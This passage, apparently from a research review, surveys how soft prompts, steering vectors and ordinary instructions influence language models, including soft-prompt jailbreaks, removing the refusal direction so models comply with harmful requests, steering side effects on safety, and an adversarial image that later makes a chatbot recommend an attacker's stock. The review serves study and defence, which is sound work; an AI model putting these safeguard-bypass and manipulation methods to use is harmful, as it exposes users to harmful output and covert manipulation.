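The same formula implies a stricter limit, that a prefix cannot change the ratio between the attention paid to two content tokens. That ratio is $e^{s_i}/e^{s_j}$, which contains nothing from the prefix. If a head attends twice as much to one word as to another, it still does so with a prefix, though the prefix multiplies both amounts by $1-\lambda$. Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can only bias a layer's output. A one-vector prefix always shifts the output in the same direction, and the content affects only the size of the shift. A longer prefix can shift it in more directions, but the trained prefixes they examined divided attention among their own vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

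Petrov and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85%, but when they trained only a prefix for the same task, accuracy was 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digit first, and no prefix could make it attend to the largest first.

They then trained a model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two) without telling it which task each example required, so it had to guess. A prefix trained for any one of the tasks raised accuracy on it from about a quarter to at least 90%. In a deeper model, a prefix even got the model to do a task that was not in the training data, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix trained to make the model count how often each digit appeared reached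 only 1%. The counting task can be learned with few trained values, because in a smaller model LoRA reached 92% on it with the same number of them as a 12-vector prefix that scored 0%.

On this account, a prefix selects or combines abilities already in the weights, so it wouldn't need to contain the flexible behaviour that pursuing a goal requires. If a model can already pursue an outcome when given a written instruction, a fixed bias might be enough to select that behaviour, and the model's own layers would do the adapting. A prefix could not supply the ability to a model that lacks it.

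### Deeper layers and wider theorems

The restriction on relative attention holds exactly only while a layer's inputs stay the same. A bias added in the first layer changes the second layer's inputs, and so can change which words the second layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues analyzed two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix added terms to the second layer's scores that each depended on only one content token, whereas full retraining could also change how a head matches pairs of tokens. The researchers thought deeper models would remain limited, but most of their experiments used toy problems, and they left open how far the limits apply to large models.

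Wang and colleagues found that prefixes did visibly rearrange attention in the final layer of larger models, though they showed this with single example inputs. They also compared internal representations before and after tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell to 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. LoRA left it at 0.998. A longer prefix evidently changes the representations more, but a large change doesn't guarantee good control, since LoRA changed them far less and performed better.

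Several theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function in a broad class, but also identifies weaker transformers on which prompt tuning fails. According to a review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a later proof needs only one attention head, but it doesn't show that training would find the right prefix.

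The required length can also be very large. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed, $p$ the number of input dimensions and $\beta$ a measure of how smooth the function is. With $\beta = 1$, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 for ten dimensions and by about $10^{15}$ for a hundred.

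The most surprising result concerns a network that has learned nothing. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, took a single attention layer with random weights and proved that, for any function in a wide class, some soft prompt almost surely makes the network approximate it. They choose $n$ sample points $x_i$ at which they know the function's value $y_i$, and solve equations for $n$ prompt vectors, one for each sample. The vectors are built so that attention to sample $i$ depends on how close it lies to the query $x$, and the output is approximately

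$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\; y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This is an average of the stored values in which the nearest samples count most. In terms of the earlier formula, it is attention over the prefix alone, and Hsu and Lai raise the prefix's scores until $\lambda$ is almost 1.

Their theorem doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues. The content here is one query token, so there is no relative attention over content to change, and the prompt holds a table of the answers. Petrov and colleagues had similarly designed a transformer in which one trained vector could produce any chosen output sequence, because each number in the vector encoded one output token. They pointed out that ordinary language models don't work as lookup tables like this.

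*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a more realistic case between these extremes, a network trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Soft prompts consistently improved its predictions on new kinds of coin, but could not adapt it optimally when the coin was always one of two known types. After any run of flips, an ideal predictor trained on the original coins gives the most weight to one value of the bias and less to values further away. The two-coin problem requires putting weight on two separate values and none in between. Soft prompts could not overcome this limit even though their vectors don't have to match tokens in the vocabulary.

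### Attacks through the embedding space

Refusal is a natural target for soft prompts, which select among a model's existing abilities. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained vectors, inserted after a harmful request, to make an open model begin its reply by agreeing. Their universal version trained a single set of vectors to minimize the average loss over all the training requests, as searches for text triggers do.

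Soft prompt vectors at the front of a conversation can't attend to anything after them, so the model processes them the same way for every request. Vectors placed after a request take in information from it at each layer, and Petrov and colleagues noted that their limits on soft prompts don't necessarily cover this arrangement.

Schwinn and colleagues trained a universal attack on 130 requests, a quarter of their collection, and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen requests after 90 training steps. Retraining Llama 2's weights to remove its safety training succeeded on 88.8% after 50 steps. They also reported rates close to 100% for the attack, but those count a request as a success if any of the many versions produced during training worked on it, so they don't measure how well any single version works.

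For comparison, the text suffix that Zou and colleagues tuned on 25 requests had worked on 84% of new ones with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gap between 84% and 93.6% isn't large, and it is hard to interpret because the training sets differed in size. Searching beyond the vocabulary's tokens brought a clearer gain in speed. An attack on a single request needed nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text searches.

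On Vicuna, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of trained vectors grew, and the final version of an attack did worse than earlier ones. Schwinn and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the vectors fit the target replies so closely that they no longer produced useful answers. All of these models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the figures are not estimates for current systems.

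### From a persona to a prompt

The same training could aim for a persona instead of an agreeable opening by using answers written in that persona's manner as the targets. Similarly, Li and Liang suggested in 2021 training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data. If Petrov and colleagues are right, a persona prefix would mostly select a manner the model had already learned from its training text.

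Recent work starts from the persona's trace inside the model and looks for words that match it. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, studied sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards. They call these personas, though each is closer to a single trait. To represent a trait they computed a direction $v$ in the model's activations, in the simplest version the difference between the averages for examples with and without it. They then searched for a prompt $t$, made of ordinary tokens, that scores highly on

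$$f(t) = -\frac{\langle e(t),\, v\rangle}{\lVert e(t)\rVert}$$

where $e(t)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token in one chosen layer. The minus sign means that a good prompt points away from the trait. Reversing it would turn the search towards the trait, but their experiments set out to suppress unwanted behaviour. A second term penalizes improbable strings of tokens, and the search keeps a range of prompts that trade fluency against strength.

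The prompts Saini and colleagues found brought the sycophancy rate to 49.90%, against 79.24% in the comparison they highlight. A model that chose between two answers at random would also agree with the user about half the time, so this score alone doesn't show whether the model was candid or confused. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragments or mixtures of languages, even with the penalty, but anyone could type them, unlike a soft prompt.

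This search also differs from most of the earlier ones because it targets an internal state instead of specific words, so the answers can vary with the question. That makes it a better way to look for a prompt that changes the model's character. It still doesn't select for a goal, because the formula rewards a direction in one layer regardless of what the model's answers bring about.

### What an untypable prompt can prove

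A model's behaviour under a soft prompt is weak evidence about the model if the prompt might contain that behaviour itself. Hsu and Lai's random network had no abilities of its own, yet the right prompt made it compute almost anything. When an experimenter trains the thousands of numbers in a soft prompt until a model gives some answer, the answer may likewise have come from the prompt.

Held-out tests can separate the two sources. Schwinn and colleagues optimized their harmful-request attack only to produce an agreeable opening, so any detailed instructions that followed for an unseen request must have come from the weights. But their main test counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, and they did not check whether the answers were correct.

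Another of their experiments did check whether the answers came from the model or the soft prompt. Other researchers had retrained a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, which cut its score on 55 questions from 34.5% to 3.6%. Schwinn and colleagues trained a soft prompt on a quarter of the questions, using target replies that gave away none of the answers, and it recovered the right answers to 28.6% of the remaining questions. The soft prompt could not have contained those answers, so the model had not forgotten them. However, a question counted as answered if any of many attempts contained the right answer, and sampling 100 replies per question without a soft prompt recovered 27.8%.

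Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts can't add new abilities, then an adversarial prompt that gets harmful behaviour out of a safety-trained model shows that training masked the behaviour without removing it. This is plausible for refusals, which text suffixes can also bypass. It is less certain for soft prompts in general, because the claim that they can't add abilities rests mainly on small models and on vectors placed before the content.

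Even a sound demonstration of this kind shows that a model can produce a behaviour without showing that its users can trigger it. The distinction hardly matters for a model with published weights, since anyone who downloads it can insert the vectors. For a model behind a text interface, a soft prompt is a warning that some input to the network produces the behaviour, but only a search over real tokens can show whether a user could trigger it.

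Using a soft prompt as evidence of a hidden goal would require more than any of these experiments attempted. The training examples would have to cover only a few situations, and the test would have to include situations where the same outcome requires different actions. Training an equally long prompt in the same way on a copy of the model with scrambled weights would show how much of the result the vectors could produce by themselves.

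## What does a steering vector carry from one prompt to the next?

A prefix competes with the rest of the text for attention, so its direct share shrinks as the text grows. A steering vector isn't subject to this competition because software adds it directly to the model's activations, with the same strength at the ten-thousandth token as at the first, although the model's behaviour may still change over many turns. Steering experiments therefore show fairly directly how a constant influence can affect the model across different prompts.

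### Building a vector from contrasts

The most widely used recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts with questions that have two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "yes" as the honest answer. The experimenter runs the model on the question with each answer attached and records the activations at the answer token in one layer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, write the vector as the average difference over $N$ questions:

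$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^{-}$ is the answer that does not. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, and averaging should cancel differences specific to individual questions.

To steer the model, the software adds $\alpha v$ to the activations in the chosen layer. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour, and a large $\alpha$ tends to garble the text. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a set of validation questions, then used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat for every behaviour. Using one fixed layer is normal, but *Where to Steer* (2026) points out that the best layer varies from one input to another.

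An experimenter can also train the vector with gradients, as with a soft prompt. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who optimized vectors on a single example and reported that these vectors control safety-relevant behaviour. Even a vector trained on many examples may not generalize far. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes one trained on 48,000 examples of a task based on a random neural network. It worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on perturbed ones.

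### The refusal direction

The best-known steering vector controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations over 128 harmless instructions from its average over 128 harmful ones. They did this for every layer and every template marker after the instruction, then kept the vector that best switched refusal on and off in a validation set. Adding it made chat models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

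To switch refusal off, they removed the direction from every activation $x$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

where $\hat r$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ points along it. With that component gone, the models complied with harmful requests they would normally refuse. This worked on all 13 open chat models in the study, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

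Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights to remove the direction, then tested the altered models on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. So in Llama 2, at least, a written instruction could still produce refusals after the direction that normally controls them was removed.

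In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found some features that represent harm and others that represent refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that split a model's activations into many features. Turning down the harm features suppressed the refusal features much more than turning down random features did. What counts as harmful depends on the request, but the refusal that follows is nearly the same each time, which may be why one fixed vector controls refusal so well.

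### Persona vectors

A character trait is a harder test, because it should show up differently in every answer. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers write one set of instructions that brings out a trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that score well on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. The method is easy enough to repeat that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to a list of 240 traits.

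Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and tested them on 20 neutral prompts that were not used to make them. The vectors raised the trait scores, though the humour score barely changed in the base model. In their example, an evil model advises someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. The vector makes malice more likely and the model applies it to the situation in the prompt, so the vector doesn't need to contain anything about wallets.

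In their main experiment, they extracted vectors at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to study where these directions come from. Vectors from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, could steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B. These results suggest that a persona vector selects a character the model already has, much as a prefix seems to select an existing ability.

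### When steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many questions. Tan and colleagues tested vectors for 40 behaviours on held-out questions from the same collections as the training questions. They measured how much increasing $\alpha$ changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, before the model turns those scores into probabilities. For many behaviours the effect varied widely between questions, and for several, the gap moved in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

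The format of the questions was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had randomized which answer was labelled A and which was labelled B, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either letter. Steering still worked better when the desired answer had one particular label, and the better label depended on the behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about any steering result that comes from multiple-choice questions alone.

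They then added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly kept working, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise show.

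In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering works better for some behaviours than others. Across 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another. Rewriting the training prompts in seven formats didn't help much. Steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer separated cleanly along the vector, and when the individual activation differences, which are averaged to make the vector, pointed in the same direction.

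A little algebra shows why a shared direction matters. Suppose the difference for question $i$ is a shared part $c$ plus a part $e_i$ peculiar to that question, and that the peculiar parts average to zero:

$$h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h(x_i, y_i^{-}) = c + e_i, \qquad v = c$$

The steering vector $v$ contains the shared component $c$ but not the question-specific components $e_i$. If each $e_i$ is at right angles to $c$ and three times as long, the cosine similarity between $v$ and a typical difference is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Steering then adds the same $c$ to every question, even though most of the difference between the two answers to any one question is in $e_i$.

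*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in 2026, extended this work. For most behaviours, about 150 pairs of answers were enough for a stable vector, and the behaviours that steered well needed fewer. More data would therefore make an unreliable vector more precise but not more reliable. Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple to capture behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way.

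For behaviours that steer badly, activations for the two kinds of answer overlap along the steering vector, but in the thesis Braun found other directions that separate them completely. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Braun searched for the directions and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and with so many more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost always separate any two groups, even random ones.

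Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviours they considered most steerable, all of them broad attitudes: corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), power-seeking and self-awareness. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that a trait transfers to a new task only to the extent that it fits naturally there, and that combining several traits weakens each one and makes the text less coherent.

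### Side effects on safety

A vector can also carry effects its maker didn't intend. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied vectors for traits such as openness, hallucination and self-awareness to six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple attacks, such as telling the model not to apologize or refuse. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With plain requests, the change was usually under 15 points.

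A trait's meaning was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected refusals. Steering towards sycophancy made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them refuse more. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors, though in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

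In those five models, removing the overlap typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25%, when it should have solved the problem. Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a better direction to remove, one that would restore refusals without losing the vector's intended effect or adding refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate across three traits and seven kinds of attack.

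| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. Most of the damage to safety therefore came from a part of the vector that the trait didn't need. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that even a vector meant only to make a model more helpful with harmless requests can weaken the model's defences. It also reports that including harmful requests paired with refusals when building the vector reduces the problem.

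These side effects also persist, because the software adds the whole vector in every conversation. An operator who uses a vector to make a chatbot more open may also make it more vulnerable to attacks for as long as the vector stays in place.

### Using a steering vector as memory

The experiments so far used vectors that summarize many examples. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) instead stored the effect of a single remark and replayed it in a later conversation. If a user says on Monday that they can't stand jazz, can a vector stop the model from suggesting jazz on Friday?

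Jumle expected such a memory to lose most of its content. When the remark is still in the context, attention recomputes its effect for each question. A stored vector is a fixed average of that effect, so it can keep only the part common to all later questions. The arithmetic is the same as before, with $c$ as the common part and $e_i$ as the part that depends on the question.

To store a remark, Jumle ran a model on an ordinary follow-up message twice, once after the remark and once after a reference text or nothing at all. The stored shift is the weighted average difference over the tokens $t$ of the follow-up:

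$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,\big(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger where the model is less certain of the next token. Each remark had three follow-ups, and the software stored each shift under a summary of the follow-up's topic. In a new conversation, it compared the user's text with these summaries and added the stored shift, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, only if the match was close enough. The software did all this without changing the model's weights.

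Jumle tested 41 remarks on two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, adding the shifts in three late layers. The remarks comprised 12 facts, such as the name of the user's dog, 15 broad leanings, such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 specific preferences, such as a favourite genre. Qwen3.5-9B also judged the replies. Before running the experiment, Jumle wrote down the predictions and the rules for deciding whether each held.

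The memory rarely changed replies to unrelated prompts. At $\alpha = 2$, about 98% of these replies matched, token for token, the replies generated without any memory. When the software added the shift regardless of topic, at most 10% matched. The failures below therefore happened in conversations where the memory was supposed to apply.

### Facts and leanings

The steering vectors carried facts poorly. On requests that needed the fact, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister, the 2B model used it correctly in a coherent reply at most 15% of the time and the 9B model at most 12%. With the fact in the context, the rates were 96% and 98%. Raising the steering strength to 2 made most replies mention the fact without using it properly, usually by repeating one word. When asked for the dog's name, for example, the model might just keep repeating "Pepper".

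The vector had apparently stored an instruction to say a word. Jumle translated the shift into vocabulary scores at each layer, and the dog's name reached the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. Halfway through the network, the token for a typical fact ranked around 70,000th out of about 248,000.

The models couldn't use the memory as a premise either. Without it, they answered "no" to every yes/no question about the facts, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set. With the facts in context, they scored 94%. The memory didn't raise accuracy at any strength, and at $\alpha = 2$ it lowered the 2B model's accuracy by 15 points.

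A separate test on seven facts supports the idea that attention retrieves a fact when the model is asked about it. Jumle ran the same prompt with two different dog names and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at the position of the name switched the answer completely until late in the network, while copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. So the fact stayed where the user had stated it, and there was no representation of it elsewhere for an added vector to reproduce.

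Leanings did better, as predicted, but only in a narrow range of steering strengths. Jumle scored each coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user's leaning, −1 if they went against it, and everything else 0. At $\alpha = 1$, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 on the 2B model and 0.11 on the 9B, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the remark itself was in context. At $\alpha = 2$, the judge rated 61% of replies incoherent on the 2B model and 41% on the 9B, and the gain was no longer clearly different from zero.

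The prediction about leanings therefore failed its pre-registered test on both models. The test required a gain at both strengths and a clear difference from every control, including a random vector and a shift stored from a different remark. Jumle attributes the failure partly to the original judge, which was strict about coherence. When three judges from other model families voted on each reply, the gains at $\alpha = 2$ were 0.36 and 0.28, clearly different from the controls.

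The pass from the three-judge vote is not very reliable, because Jumle added the vote after seeing the original results and none of the judges produced a pass alone. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had also failed a basic check, since the relevant word was missing from 48% of the replies it credited with using a fact. Leanings probably do transfer a little, since the gains at $\alpha = 1$ appeared again in a second set of samples.

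Among the leanings, the effect was strong for vegetarians, vegans, early risers and people who prefer quiet, but absent for users with celiac disease, lactose intolerance or young children. A push towards vegetables suits a vegetarian in most conversations about food, but avoiding gluten requires checking each dish. This fits the fixed-average account, although there are only a few items of each kind and Jumle doesn't draw this conclusion.

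### Dislikes recalled as likes

When Jumle stored a user's remark about disliking jazz, the memory could steer the user away from jazz or towards it, depending on the text Jumle subtracted.

Suppose the remark "I can't stand jazz" contributes a topic, jazz, and an attitude, dislike. Subtracting the effect of "I'm a huge jazz fan" cancels the topic and leaves the attitude. Subtracting the average effect of remarks about disliking other genres, such as rock and classical, cancels the attitude they share and leaves the topic. Subtracting nothing leaves both, but the topic has the stronger effect because models represent negation weakly. In a conversation about what to listen to, a push towards the topic of jazz makes the model recommend jazz.

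| Subtracted text | What mainly remains | Change on 2B | Change on 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite remark | Attitude | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Average of similar dislikes | Topic | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | Topic and attitude | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Positive numbers mean that replies avoided the disliked thing more than they did without the memory. With the average of similar dislikes as the reference, the 9B model recommended jazz classics by Miles Davis and Bill Evans when asked for cooking music. The reversal passed its pre-registered test on both models, and two judges from other families agreed. The evidence covers only seven or eight dislikes in two fairly small models from one family, and no person checked the labels.

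### A goal as a constant shift

If the fixed-average account is right, a steering vector should carry goals poorly. A chatbot with a written instruction to sell one phone can suit its pitch to each customer. Averaging the instruction's effect over many such conversations would keep what they share, probably the phone itself and a friendly tone, but lose whatever makes the pitch depend on the customer. The steered model would presumably still praise the phone to the customer who buys whatever chatbots criticize.

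A constant vector may be able to carry a goal that requires different actions in different situations. The persona vector for evil is the same for every question, but the model's answers differ because later layers combine the shift with the rest of the context. If the model represented "make this sale" the same way in every situation and derived its actions from that representation, a vector could carry the representation and the model could adapt its actions to the situation. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work was the starting point for Jumle's study, stored an agent's skills as steering vectors with good results, and skills also have to adapt to the task.

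Jumle's experiment doesn't settle the question because it added the shifts in late layers, where little computation remains. Jumle chose those layers because, in a preliminary search through layers 4 to 23 of the 2B model, effects specific to a fact appeared only in the last five layers. But that search covered only some of the items on one small model, and its results for facts may not hold for goals.

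A goal usually contains facts, however. The chatbot has to know which phone to sell and reason from that knowledge, but the stored facts never worked as premises. A steering vector might therefore supply the pushy sales manner, while a line of text has to supply the name of the phone. Broader aims such as power-seeking need fewer particulars, and they are among the easiest behaviours to steer. Li and Kasneci checked their power-seeking vector on open-ended answers, but they scored how strongly each answer expressed a wish for power, which doesn't show that the model would take different steps to gain it in different situations.

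A more direct test would build the vector from the difference between conversations in which the system prompt tells the model to sell the phone and the same conversations with the opposite instruction. The experimenter would then remove the instruction, add the vector and bring in the customer who distrusts chatbots. The choice of what to subtract would matter most if the goal were to prevent something. If a vector meant to keep customers from buying a rival's phone were built like Jumle's reversed dislikes, it could make the model recommend that phone.

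## Does the effect last through a long conversation?

Nearly all the tests described so far ended after one reply. But a customer might talk to the phone-selling chatbot for an hour, and an input that changed only the first answer would be of little use to its maker. Ordinary instructions provide a baseline for longer tests, because they too are usually given once and must keep influencing replies as the conversation adds more text.

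### How ordinary instructions fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as instructions to always be joyful or to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the new answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

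One experiment used 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 eight-round conversations, each pairing two of these prompts at random, Llama-2-70B-Chat drifted well away from its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up one attention head's attention to the system prompt in a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. The prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If the head attended equally to every token, the share would instead shrink smoothly as the text grew, as the λ formula for prefixes implies. They explain the pattern using an idealized model, in which the tokens a chatbot writes stay within a narrow cone of directions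 in its activation space, while text from someone else can point in new directions and widen the cone.

The system prompt's share of attention and the score might fall together without one causing the other, so they also tested split-softmax, a method that increases attention to the system prompt while the model runs. It balanced obeying the prompt with general performance better than either repeating the system prompt before every user message or using classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This supports attention decay as part of the cause, but strengthening the prompt would probably help even if something else had weakened it.

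Newer models still drift, but at very different speeds. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They used the system prompt to tell it to work a concept, such as islands or harsh art criticism, into every reply. After the opening request, the user asked follow-up questions that relied on earlier replies and never named a subject. A second model judged whether the concept was at least somewhat present and the text at least somewhat fluent. The share of replies that met both standards fell from 91% in the first three turns to 71% in the last three.

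*DIAL* (2026) reports a much faster decline in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The first user message contained the instruction, and nine more requests followed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the concept was 1.44 in the first reply, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, compared with 0.16 without any instruction.

Gemma doesn't necessarily forget faster than Qwen. A system prompt that requests something in every response applies throughout the conversation, whereas a model could reasonably apply an instruction in one message to that message only. This explanation also fits the timing, since over half of the loss came between the first and second replies, when little new text had accumulated. Follow-up questions about earlier replies also repeatedly return the conversation to text that already contains the concept.

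### An image that waits for its topic

The delayed image attack mentioned earlier has a harder task than a system prompt, because it must change one answer and leave the others alone. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein imagine an attacker who makes tiny changes to an attractive photograph and posts it online. A user downloads it, asks a chatbot where it was taken, and then talks about other things while the photograph stays in the context. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the chatbot recommends the one the attacker chose.

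The search for such an image has two aims, which it pursues together. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the altered image, $t_a$ an ordinary opening question about it and $y_a$ the normal answer. Let $t_b$ be the later question on the chosen topic, $y_b$ the prescribed recommendation, and $c_k$ the conversation before turn $k$. The search looks for the image that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) \;+\; \log p(y_b \mid c_k, t_b, \tilde{x})$$

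while no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range. The first term keeps the opening answer normal, which Schlarmann and Hein call benign anchoring. The second makes the recommendation likely when the topic comes up. During the search, $k$ keeps changing. The conversation starts with only the opening exchange, grows a turn at a time until the question on the chosen topic comes at the eighth turn, and then goes back to the beginning. They call this context-cycling.

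The researchers attacked three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They altered 20 photographs for each of four prescribed answers, which recommended a particular phone, a car that doesn't exist, a political party and a stock. In the tests, the user asked the opening question, then up to 25 unrelated questions, then the question on the chosen topic. The longest tests ran for 27 turns, more than three times the longest conversation in the search. The search had used the model's normal replies for the earlier turns, but in the tests the model wrote every reply with the altered image in its context.

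The search did not use two of the three sets of unrelated questions. One of these switched between subjects such as snooker, heat pumps and peer review, and the other was a continuous conversation about planning a holiday. By the end of a conversation, more than 10,000 tokens could separate the image from the question that mattered.

An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the prescribed recommendation, named none of the listed alternatives, and hadn't mentioned the recommendation in any earlier reply. The attack succeeded by this standard on at least some photographs for every combination of model and target, including in conversations it had not been tuned on. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Rewording both the opening question and the later one reduced success only slightly. Images made on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two versions of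 it that other developers had trained further, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine.

An average over 20 photographs understates the danger, because an attacker who has a copy of the model can test each picture privately and post only those that work. But the attack needs that copy, and Schlarmann and Hein didn't show that their images transfer to models available only through an online service.

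Four people checked a sample of the conversations counted as successes. They agreed with the automatic scoring every time and judged 95.2% of the replies to unrelated questions helpful. But the model sometimes answered these questions oddly. In one example, a user who had shown it a picture of a landmark asked how to organize an email inbox, and the model began by explaining that the picture could not be used for that.

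The models often added their own reasons for the recommendation. Qwen2.5-VL listed many specifications for the phone, most of them false, even though the phone was released after the model. In one case, Qwen3-VL followed the stock tip by warning that the share price was volatile and suggesting that the user consult a financial adviser. The image evidently determined the recommendation but didn't change how the model usually gives advice.

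### Persistence had to be part of the search

Schlarmann and Hein also removed the parts of their method one at a time, using Qwen3-VL and the stock recommendation. The simplest version searched for an image that produced the recommendation in answer to one question at the first turn, much as earlier image attacks had. It failed almost completely in any longer conversation. Adding the benign opening answer helped in very short conversations. Adding eight turns to the search helped considerably at every length. Varying the number of turns worked best, especially late in the conversation.

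The simplest version sometimes produced the recommendation at the right moment, but it failed partly because it also gave the recommendation in replies to unrelated questions, which the strict standard counts as a failure. This usually happened early, since the rate barely changed as conversations grew longer. The benign opening answer mostly stopped these stray recommendations, and using longer conversations in the search made the effect last.

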